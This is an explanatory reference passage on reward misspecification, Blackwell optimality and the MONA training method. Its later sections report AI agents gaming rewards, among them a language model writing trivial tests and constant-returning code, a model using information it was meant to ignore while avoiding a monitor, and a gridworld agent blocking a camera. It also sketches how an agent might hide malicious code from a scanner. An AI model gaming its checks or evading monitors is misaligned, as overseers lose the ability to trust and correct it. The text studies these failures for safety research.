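Suppose the proxy pays b in the instrumental state. A discounted agent there can stay, which is worth b/(1−γ), or move, which brings 20 one step later and then a slow return for another round. The two options are equal at

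γ = (20 − b) / (19.8 + 0.01·b).

For b = 1 this gives γ ≈ 0.959, an effective horizon of about 24 steps. The agent goes round the cycle, as the designer wants, for any γ between 0 and this threshold, and stays in the instrumental state for any higher γ. At γ = 0 the agent is indifferent between the two actions, because the immediate reward depends only on the current state.

| Criterion | Best behaviour under the proxy | True reward |
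|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | cycle | 0.186 per step |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.95 | cycle | 0.186 per step |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | stay in the instrumental state | −1 per step |
| Total over 100 steps, starting in the instrumental state | wait 98 steps, then move | −79 in total |
| Long-run average | stay in the instrumental state | −1 per step |
| Blackwell optimality | stay in the instrumental state | −1 per step |

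The true rewards of the endless policies are long-run averages, since that is what the designer in the example cares about.

A known deadline leads the agent to procrastinate. If the episode lasts H steps and starts in the instrumental state, the agent collects +1 for H − 1 steps and moves to the goal on the last one. Its proxy total is H + 19, but its true total is 21 − H, which is negative for any episode longer than 21 steps. In a 100-step episode, waiting earns a true total of −79, while moving at once would earn at least 19. A tester who checked only whether the agent reached the goal by the deadline would record a success.

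In this task, the average criterion is the most fragile in the sense that any false reward at the instrumental state that traps an agent at some discount factor also traps the average-reward agent, but the reverse does not hold. A false reward of 2 is harmless only at horizons below about 11 steps, one of 0.5 up to about 65 steps, and one of 0.25 up to about 377, but all three trap the average-reward agent. Below about 0.198, the false reward is too small to trap any of these agents. That threshold exists only because the agent can return to the goal, since a one-time reward adds nothing to the long-run average.

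### How preference learning produces the error

A designer who writes the reward by hand can try to reward only the terminal goal. Many systems instead learn their reward from people's choices, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A program then fits a reward function to many such choices. The standard version assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards inside the clips. If the clips' total rewards differ by x, the person picks the clip with the higher total with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

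But people also seem to consider where a clip is heading when they choose. A chess player who only wants to win may still prefer the clip that captures the opponent's queen. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model in which a person scores a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way plus the value the person assigns to the final state.

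Theorem 2 of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* covers the case where people choose by bootstrapped return but the program models their choices as depending only on rewards. Each comparison shows two single moves from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states together, and there is unlimited data. The starting state contributes equally to both moves and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. Because the program's model has no term for value, the program fits that difference as a difference in reward. The reward function it learns is V* plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1.

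Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state task. The agent gets stuck for every ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01, so the trap no longer requires a large goal reward. With M = 20, the learned rewards are 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying in the instrumental state earns 18.6 per step, while cycling earns 0.38.

Discounting hardly helps against an error of this size. By the same comparison, an agent with these learned rewards goes on to the goal only if γ is below about 0.06, an effective horizon barely longer than one step. The tolerance of a 20-step horizon in the table above therefore depends on the conflation being slight, and according to Theorem 2, standard preference learning can make it complete. With longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect some mixture of reward and value instead.

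Confusing progress with reward is sometimes harmless. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that a program can safely use the optimal advantage as a reward. The optimal advantage measures how far an action falls short of the best one available in the same state, so the best action always scores zero and an agent gains nothing by delaying. But agents did badly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

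Marklund and Van Roy suggest learning the reward and the value together, as separate functions. They tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so valued the other corners highly. The program recovered the same reward function from both. Even on this small grid, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it learned more slowly when the values were large compared with the rewards. Showing clips that ended in the same state sped up learning because the values then cancelled. The simulated people followed the assumed model of choice exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the method would separate means from ends in real people's choices. Marklund and colleagues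 suspect that perfect separation may be too difficult.

### Observed cases and hypothetical ones

Two features of the environment make the three-state task so sensitive, and Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever both occur:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

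Proponents of this view take their main observed case from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which researchers trained agents on nine video games without giving them the score. The agents learned from demonstrations and from a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In one test, they froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent's predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed.

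In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. A video shows the trained agent stuck at the top rung, and the proxy reward is high as it moves up. The agent can stay on the rung indefinitely, but according to Marklund and colleagues, the key completes the level and cannot be collected again. In Private Eye, the agent moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding and keeps collecting proxy reward without making the arrest. It sometimes jumps and misses, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect.

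The ladder is a real example of an agent lingering at a means to its goal, but it is weak evidence about average reward. Ibarz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or about seven seconds of play. They hid the ends of episodes from the agent, so it experienced the game as one continuous run. The failure therefore occurred at an ordinary discount factor, and nobody trained an average-reward agent on the same reward model for comparison.

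The source of the error is also in doubt. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, presents the ladder as a result of human choices that express anticipated reward. Yet the frozen model appears to come from runs in which a program compared the clips by their true game score. Such a program does not look ahead, so Theorem 2 would not explain the mistake. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the error to imprecise timing. A label applies to a whole clip and doesn't identify the moment that earned the points, so a model can easily credit the steps just before a reward. The effect on the agent is much the same as conflation, but a better model of human choice would not prevent it.

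Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human annotators fit the theory better. The annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in promising directions. According to the researchers, this feedback created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When annotators kept judging new clips during training, they could mark an exploit as bad soon after it became common.

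The other two illustrations are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist treats obsessive-compulsive disorder with exposure therapy, asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. A reward learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapy sessions would probably credit each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no further reward, so the therapist could collect the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues concede that a well-meaning provider would notice and patch this, but they expect another instrumental goal to take its place.

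The second example concerns shutdown. Infanger, Marklund and Van Roy (2025) label this one hypothetical too, in slides for a talk on *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Suppose a person's terminal goal is for the agent to switch itself off. Steps towards switching off then have value as means to that goal, and a reward function that conflates means with ends rewards them. The agent can collect that reward repeatedly only if it never completes the last step. This differs from the better-known worry that an agent will avoid shutdown as a means to some other goal.

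### How much the example proves

The example is consistent with the 2ε bound on the loss from a reward error, where ε is the largest error in any state. The proxy is off by 2 in the instrumental state, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4 per step, and the agent loses 1.186. An error of 2 is slight compared with the goal reward of 20, but it is more than ten times the best achievable average of 0.186. Under average reward, the comparison with the average determines the outcome, because the agent collects the 20 only once in 102 steps but can collect the error on every step.

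Theorem 1 has the same ambiguity. It holds the degree of conflation fixed while the goal reward grows, and so does the value of the instrumental state. At β = 0.1 and M = 1,000, the mistaken reward is about 100 per step. The reward function is still 90 per cent correct as a blend, but few designers would call an error of 100 slight if they saw it written down. The theorem is more worrying for learned rewards, where nobody writes the number down and the error scales automatically with how much people care about the goal.

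Theorem 1 covers one three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. Their later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives more general conditions for disaster but traces the danger to the agent's competence.

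The damage may also be easier to repair than the size of the loss suggests. In the three-state task, correcting one number restores the best policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, based a method on the idea that a few such corrections are often enough. The method collects preferences between the trained agent's behaviour and a reference policy's, then mainly lowers the rewards that those preferences show to be too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. This kind of repair still requires someone to see the agent loitering and recognise it as a failure.

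The ranking of criteria also depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the proxy makes the penalty for the instrumental state 15 instead of 1. A round of the cycle still earns 5, so the average-reward agent keeps cycling, as it should. A discounted agent chooses to enter the instrumental state only if 20γ exceeds 15, so with an effective horizon below four steps it prefers to stay in the common state forever. The average-reward agent therefore still behaves correctly with an error of 14 in this direction, although an error of 1.2 in the other direction is enough to trap it.

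## Blackwell optimality and very small recurring errors

In the three-state task, the Blackwell-optimal agent fell into the same trap as the average-reward agent, even though its criterion also counts early rewards. Early rewards affect its choice only when two policies have exactly the same gain, and a tiny recurring error in the reward is enough to make the gains differ.

### The appeal of Blackwell optimality

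A designer who adopts Blackwell optimality doesn't have to choose a discount factor. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, consider it useful where the discount factor has no natural meaning, is unknown, or is very close to 1. In their example of medical treatment, the long-term goal is usually that the patient survives to discharge, but doctors also care about the patient's condition along the way, and Blackwell optimality takes account of both.

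Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, judges every other horizon against Blackwell optimality. A child who eats candy before bed acts optimally at γ = 0, but a parent objects because of the bad night that follows. Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it is below the threshold past which the Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, so even 0.999 is myopic in some tasks.

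This standard assumes the reward is right. Denis cites the CoastRunners boat as an example of an optimal solution that people still find unsatisfactory, but a longer horizon would have made circling the lagoon more attractive.

### Gain first, then bias

The discounted value of a fixed policy that starts in state s has three parts:

V(s) = g(s)/(1−γ) + b(s) + a remainder that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

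Here g is the policy's gain and b is its bias. The first term is what the policy would be worth if it earned its long-run rate from the first step, and the bias corrects for the early rewards. For example, a policy that earns 10 on the first step and 1 on every later step has a gain of 1 and a bias of 9. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 100 + 9 = 109. Manuel Schneckenreither's argument against standard discounting starts from the same expansion.

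As γ approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the bias stays fixed, so any difference in gain, however small, outweighs any difference in bias once γ is close enough to 1. Bias matters only between policies with equal gain, and the remainder matters only between policies that tie on both. For example, a policy that earns a single reward of 1 now and a policy that earns it one step later both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1, but their discounted values are 1 and γ, so Blackwell optimality favours the policy that earns it now.

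Arthur Veinott turned this order of precedence into a hierarchy in 1969. A policy is optimal at level −1 if it has the highest gain, and at level 0 if it also has the highest bias among the policies with that gain. Each later level compares one more term of the remainder among the policies still tied. A Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every level. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), Veinott showed that checking up to level n−2 is enough in a task with n states.

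Every finite task has a deterministic Blackwell-optimal policy, because the ranking of deterministic policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. Each policy's discounted value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios can cross only finitely many times unless they are identical. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, the total number of crossings is also finite.

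This guarantee can fail if the designer plans for the worst case over a range of possible transition probabilities. Grand-Clément and colleagues constructed a task in which the worst-case values of two actions keep crossing as γ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal. They also showed that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists for nearly all the ranges people use in practice, provided the range for each action is independent of the others.

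### A false reward of 0.001

The following example is this reference's own. An agent chooses once between two paths:

- Path A pays 10 immediately and then 1 per step forever.
- Path B pays nothing immediately and then 1.001 per step forever. The extra 0.001 is an error in the proxy reward, and the true reward is 1 per step.

Their discounted values under the proxy are

A: 10 + γ/(1−γ)

B: 1.001 · γ/(1−γ).

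Path B has the higher value only if 0.001 · γ/(1−γ) exceeds 10. That requires γ above 10,000/10,001 (about 0.9999), or an effective horizon of more than 10,001 steps. Blackwell optimality still selects B, because B is better for every γ between that threshold and 1.

| | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Path A, true reward and proxy | 1 | 9 |
| Path B, true reward | 1 | −1 |
| Path B, proxy | 1.001 | −1.001 |

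Because the gains are equal under the true reward, the policies are ranked by bias, and A correctly ranks higher. Under the proxy, the gains differ by a thousandth, so the bias no longer affects the ranking.

A discounted agent can tolerate a larger error. The shorter its horizon, the larger the false reward has to be before B looks better:

| Criterion | False reward per step above which B looks better |
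|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 0.101 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | 0.010 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9999 | 0.001 |
| Long-run average | 0 |
| Blackwell optimality | 0 |

An agent trained with the common discount factor γ = 0.99 would ignore the recurring reward error of 0.001. The error determines the optimal policy once the horizon reaches 10,001 steps, which is about 17 minutes for a robot that makes ten decisions a second and 27 years for a program that makes one a day.

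The 10 can also stand for a harm that the agent avoids. Subtracting 10 from the first reward on both paths doesn't change which path the agent chooses. Path A then starts with a reward of 0 and path B with a reward of −10, perhaps because the agent breaks something irreplaceable. The Blackwell-optimal agent still chooses path B, accepting that harm in exchange for an erroneous reward of 0.001 per step.

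A larger penalty doesn't help, just as no prize for finishing could keep the average-reward boat out of the lagoon. If the harm counts as 1,000,000, a discounted agent avoids it up to an effective horizon of about a billion steps, but the Blackwell-optimal agent still takes path B. The 2ε bound from earlier still holds because path B earns exactly as much true reward per step as path A in the long run, a measure that leaves out the harm.

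The designer can protect against this by representing the harm as a continuing loss. If the proxy subtracts 0.01 at every step after the breakage, path B has a gain of 0.991, and both the average-reward agent and the Blackwell-optimal agent avoid it. However, a Blackwell-optimal agent would accept a one-time loss of any size to avoid a permanent penalty of 0.01 per step, even if the penalty were a mistake.

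### Which tasks are sensitive to tiny errors

Tiny errors do this damage only when policies lead to different long-run routines with equal or nearly equal true gains. If paths A and B led to the same routine, the false 0.001 would apply to both, and the 10 would determine which path is optimal.

In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2025) give a precise version of this condition for tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Their version relies on a property they call Bellman optimality. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other action in any state would lead to a higher gain or, with the gain unchanged, to a higher sum of immediate reward and later bias. Several policies can be Bellman optimal even when only one of them has the highest bias.

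If exactly one policy is Bellman optimal, it is also the only Blackwell-optimal policy, and it remains the only optimal policy under any reward error smaller than a certain margin. Boone and Tuynman give a formula for a safe margin. It is wider when the best actions clearly beat the alternatives, and narrower when biases vary a lot between states or the agent takes a long time to reach its routine.

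If several policies are Bellman optimal, there is no margin for error. If any of them settles into the same routine wherever it starts, an arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transition probabilities can make that policy the only one with the highest gain, and so the only Blackwell-optimal one.

Exact ties are common in hand-written rewards, where many states give a reward of 0 or 1. A learned reward model is unlikely to give two different routines exactly the same average reward, even if people consider them equally good. Small inaccuracies in the model determine which routine has the higher average, so in practice Blackwell optimality would often favor the same routine as the average-reward criterion.

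### How close to 1 is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which every policy that is optimal for the discounted sum is also Blackwell optimal, and therefore average optimal. Anyone who knows the threshold can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with a discount factor above it. They also proved an upper bound on the threshold that depends on the number of states, the size of the rewards, and the number of digits needed to write down the rewards and transition probabilities.

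The two-path example shows why the formula has to include precision. A false reward of 0.001 gives a threshold that corresponds to a horizon of about 10,000 steps, and a false reward of 0.000001 raises the horizon to about 10 million. Without a limit on the number of decimal places, the threshold can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, have since proved a tighter limit. Suppose a task has n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. An effective horizon above

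1 + 4 · W · M^(n−1) · C(n+1, k)

is then always long enough. Here k is (n+1)/2 rounded down, and C(n+1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n+1. To apply this to the two paths, multiply all the rewards by 1,000 so that they are whole numbers. With three states, W = 10,000 and M = 1, the limit is 240,001 steps, compared with an actual threshold of 10,001.

Randomness can make the required horizon enormous. With ten states, W = 1 and M = 10, the limit is about 1.8 trillion steps. Some tasks of this size do need a very long horizon, and Allamigeon and colleagues describe one that needs about a billion steps. In that task, the agent can either stay where it is for a reward of 0 or make an attempt that gives a reward of −1. An attempt succeeds only if nine one-in-ten chances all succeed in a row, after which the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

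The Blackwell-optimal policy keeps giving up reward on attempts until one succeeds, which takes a billion attempts on average. If the prize has value only because of an error in the proxy, the agent loses about a billion in true reward and gains nothing. A discounted agent with a horizon of a million steps would never make the first attempt.

In a task without randomness, a much shorter horizon is enough to guarantee the highest gain. For ten states and W = 1, the corresponding limit is 661 steps.

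### Learning a Blackwell-optimal policy

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the task exactly. An agent that has to learn the task may be unable to tell a Blackwell-optimal policy from a slightly worse one.

Denis illustrates the difficulty with a long corridor. The agent can stay at the near end for a small reward at every step, or walk H steps to the far end and earn 1 per step there. Staying has the higher discounted value if the small reward is greater than γ^H. If the small reward is 0.5 and the corridor is 1,000 steps long, γ must be above about 0.9993 for walking to be better. Longer corridors require γ to be even closer to 1, so no fixed γ is large enough for every task of this kind.

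When the right γ is known, two choices can still have almost equal values in the state where the agent has to decide, so a slight error in the learned values can make the agent choose the wrong one. Denis concludes that even a very accurate approximation to the Blackwell-optimal values may produce a policy that does not have the highest gain.

The two-path example has the same weakness. At γ = 0.99995, path A is worth about 20,009 and path B about 20,019, so an error of 0.05 per cent in the learned values can reverse the choice. An inaccurate learner might avoid the harm by luck, but it would be just as likely to miss a real improvement of the same size.

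Boone and Tuynman reach a more favourable result for unlimited data. In their opening example, one policy collects an immediate reward of 3 and settles at a reward of 2 per step. The other collects nothing immediately and settles at 2 + θ per step, where θ is an unknown number close to zero. The second policy is better if θ is positive; otherwise, the first is better. No finite amount of noisy data can establish that θ is exactly zero. But as long as the data are consistent with zero, the first policy is the better guess, since more data would eventually reveal any other value.

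Their algorithm, HOPE, applies this idea at every level of Veinott's hierarchy. It treats differences smaller than a set tolerance as ties and moves on to the next level. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a trillion. The probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy approaches zero as the data accumulate. However, such an algorithm can stop and certify its answer at any chosen confidence level only if the task has a single Bellman-optimal policy. The same condition applies whether the aim is the highest gain, the highest bias or Blackwell optimality.

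These results concern learning the best policy for the reward the agent receives. If that reward is a faulty proxy, more data can make the behaviour worse. While the tolerance is wider than the false difference in gain, the agent can treat the routines as tied and choose between them based on the one-time harm. Once more data has narrowed the tolerance below that difference, the agent chooses the routine that the error favours.

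The learning theory also leaves out irreversible harm, because Boone and Tuynman assume that the agent can always return to any state. HOPE explores by choosing actions at random, and an agent that did this among irreplaceable objects would probably break some before learning their value.

### Stopping at a finite tolerance

Practical methods compare values only to within some tolerance, which can protect against tiny errors. Suppose an agent treats gains that differ by less than 0.01 as equal and then compares biases. It chooses path A despite the false 0.001 difference in gain. But it also ignores real improvements of less than 0.01 per step, which over a long enough period would add up to more than any one-time harm.

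The protection depends on comparing gain and bias separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues define a looser form of Blackwell optimality that uses a single tolerance. A policy qualifies if, for every γ close enough to 1, its discounted value multiplied by 1−γ is within the tolerance of the optimal value multiplied by 1−γ. A one-time harm of 10 then counts for 10·(1−γ), which approaches zero as γ approaches 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, both paths qualify, and path B would still qualify if the harm were a million.

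Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the policies that are nearly Blackwell optimal at every positive tolerance are exactly the average-optimal ones. An agent following such a policy may therefore be as indifferent to one-time harm as an average-reward agent.

### What Blackwell optimality adds to the average

The average criterion ignores one-time harm even when the reward is exactly right. Under the true reward, both paths have a gain of 1, so an average-reward agent may take either, however large the harm is. A Blackwell-optimal agent uses the harm to break the tie and takes path A.

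Ties of this kind are inherent in tasks that end at a goal and give no reward afterwards, because every policy that reaches the goal has a gain of zero. In the puddle grid described earlier, the average criterion accepts any route that eventually reaches the goal, while Blackwell optimality selects the route with the highest total reward.

Breaking ties helps only if the early rewards are accurate. Suppose two paths lead to routines with the same gain, and the proxy gives a false one-time bonus of 5 to the path that does a real harm of 3. The average-reward agent is indifferent and might take the harmless path, but the Blackwell-optimal agent always takes the harmful one.

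## The case for short optimization horizons

In several of the earlier examples, a short horizon protected the agent because the false reward needed time to add up. Defenders of short horizons also argue that if training credits each action only with the reward that follows soon afterwards, it does not reinforce actions that prepare a later exploit. This should hold even if nobody would recognise the exploit.

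Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this case most fully in *MONA* (2025). Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to stop working once future, more capable agents find plans that their overseers, the people or programs that supply the reward, cannot follow. They point to a move the Go program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The surprise was harmless because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan with a high score is a discovery or a hack.

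### Single-step and multi-step hacks

In a single-step hack, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's mistaken belief to get a good rating. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high reward. For example, an agent might block a camera and then do something the camera would have caught. Blocking the camera earns no reward on its own, and the second step would fail without it.

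A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. A chatbot's whole reply therefore counts as one step, however long it is.

Short horizons remove the reason to prepare a multi-step hack, but they don't prevent single-step ones. The one-way door with a false reward of 5, described earlier, still attracts an agent that looks only one step ahead. The boat in the lagoon gets a reward immediately for hitting a target, but only later for steering back towards targets that have yet to reappear. A fully myopic boat would therefore have no reason to time its circuits or to race.

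### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The first half of the name refers to training each action only on its immediate reward, the case γ = 0. The second half supplies the foresight that such an agent lacks. The overseer gives each action an extra reward for how much it seems to improve the agent's prospects, so the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

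r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to judge the action without observing what it leads to.

The agent acts for a whole episode as usual. The training program then splits the episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates each action on that sum alone. The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human ratings or a model that imitates them. The agent can also explain its action before the overseer rates it, but this gives it another way to win undeserved approval.

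In the three-state task from the case against average reward, the agent had to leave an instrumental state to reach the goal, but a false reward of 1 per step tempted it to stay. Combining myopia with overseer approval can remove this temptation. Suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals the true value of the state it leads to. Moving on then gets an approval of 19.8 and staying gets 18.6. Both actions also get the same false reward, so it cancels out and the myopic agent moves on.

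These same values trapped the agent when a learning program wrongly treated them as rewards, but a myopic agent never adds them up. The overseer still has to be fairly accurate, because overrating "stay" by more than about 1.2 relative to "move" would trap the myopic agent too.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Theorem 3.1 of *MONA* formalises the argument about preparation using a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that quantity, to a reward that the action is supposed to maximise.

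Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects every later state in the episode, and every later reward counts towards the score. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the agent chooses each action to maximise only the immediate reward and the approval. Later rewards still exist, but the agent has no incentive to control them or the states that produce them.

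The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the choice of objective. Under the theorem, the agent can still manipulate only the approval of its current action. It could gain by making a bad action look promising to the overseer, but not by preparing the overseer to approve of something later.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may carry over habits from other training, and selection across episodes may also affect what a trained system ends up pursuing.

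### Tests that are too easy

The first experiment gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, programming problems to solve in two steps. The model wrote ten test cases, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The code received a reward for the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

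The model could therefore do well by writing correct tests that almost any code would pass. Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards, using the score for the tests as approval. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the later reward for the code. They ran each method with ten different random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on code that returned a constant. It received a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on held-out, high-quality tests. The MONA model called Python's sorting function, and its performance kept improving. Both models tried multi-step hacks during training,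 but only ordinary training reinforced them.

Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe this affected the model's exploration in subtle ways. The task had only two steps, so it provides little evidence about long plans. MONA also left a single-step hack possible, since the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

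In a second two-step task, on loan applications, ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught the model to use information it was supposed to ignore and to avoid alerting a monitor when it did so.

An attempt to show the same contrast with two competing agents failed. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the learning set-up. Because the long horizon of ordinary training didn't produce the hack that the rewards favoured, the experiment couldn't show whether a short horizon would prevent it.

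### A camera and two boxes

The third experiment used a 4-by-4 gridworld in which the researchers could vary the horizon one step at a time. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

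The true reward subtracts 1 for the second box. The proxy reward for that box makes up for 100 extra steps, and the episode allows only 50. An agent that counts reward over the whole episode therefore always gains by hacking if it can do so in time.

The researchers calculated the agent's behaviour for different horizons and found three regions:

- **Failure:** The horizon is too short for the agent to solve the task with the approval it has.
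- **Intended behaviour:** The agent pushes one box into the hole.
- **Hacking:** The horizon is long enough for the agent to block the camera and collect both rewards.

With perfect approval, the agent needed a horizon of only one step to behave as intended. This approval was based on the value function of a policy that did the task properly, and adding random noise to it imitated a less reliable overseer. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, which brought it closer to the horizons at which it hacked. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent again needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than it did with very noisy approval.

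In a variant with four boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started to hack. The safe range of horizons therefore depends on how many steps the hack takes, and a designer who has not thought of the hack cannot know that number.

The horizon in this experiment is a hard cut-off, unlike the effective horizon of a discounted agent, so rewards past it have no weight. Long hacks are still possible. If the preparation happens to be rewarded immediately, a short-sighted agent may carry it out and then find the exploit within its horizon. Looking further ahead can also make the result worse. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a short task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

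Another test checked whether the agent avoided the hack because of its incentives or only because it happened not to discover the hack. The researchers started with a neural network that always hacked and continued its training with MONA. The network stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a network trained from scratch, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

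### Approval that depends on outcomes

In all of these experiments, the approval came from foresight. Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on simulated outcomes in the loan task. A frozen model completed the second step, and the resulting reward became the approval for the first. Training still credited each action only with its own approval, so the agent had no incentive to help its future self. The hack came back anyway, because the agent learned to steer the frozen model.

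An overseer can judge an agent's actions by foresight alone, by their real outcomes, or by something in between. Under the most cautious rule, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. Farquhar and colleagues often prefer a looser rule, under which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real environment and uses the rewards the agent collects, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

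Better forecasts can themselves be dangerous. If the overseer consults a prediction market, traders may foresee that a hack will score well and so predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack's first step without knowing why it looked promising.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test approval from learned models in the same gridworld. Heath first examined data that the original team had released from its neural-network experiments. Ordinary training ended with a hacking rate of 91.5 per cent and an intended-behaviour rate of 7.7 per cent, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent for MONA with perfect approval. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original data rather than an independent full-scale training run.

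Heath then replaced the perfect approval with the difference between two probabilities, that of intended behaviour and that of hacking, each estimated by a simple classifier. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what Heath intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe once the agent became competent.

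### What the designer gives up

MONA almost by definition gets less measured reward than ordinary training, which is a loss if the measured reward is right. Farquhar and colleagues think a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have seen its point in advance.

A MONA agent can still outperform the people it learns from. Suppose the approval for each action equals the total reward that an expert would collect after it. The agent picks the action with the highest approval, so it does at least as well as the expert from every state, whereas a program that copied the expert would only match the expert.

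The designer must also choose the size of a step. MONA gives no protection within a step, so each step must be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent can't do unacceptable harm in it. Nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time unless even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable, because developers could still detect and correct most hacks. They worried that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to evade it. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts emailing malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If training penalises the agent each time it is caught, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because the overseer wouldn't see compressing the code as useful.

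### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic, argued against myopic training in 2020. Ngo's first objection is that it demands more of the overseer. In ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions led to it. If the agent sends an email, the overseer can wait for the reply before giving a reward. A myopic overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. For AlphaGo, a simple rule for who had won was enough, while approving its moves one by one would have required a deep understanding of each.

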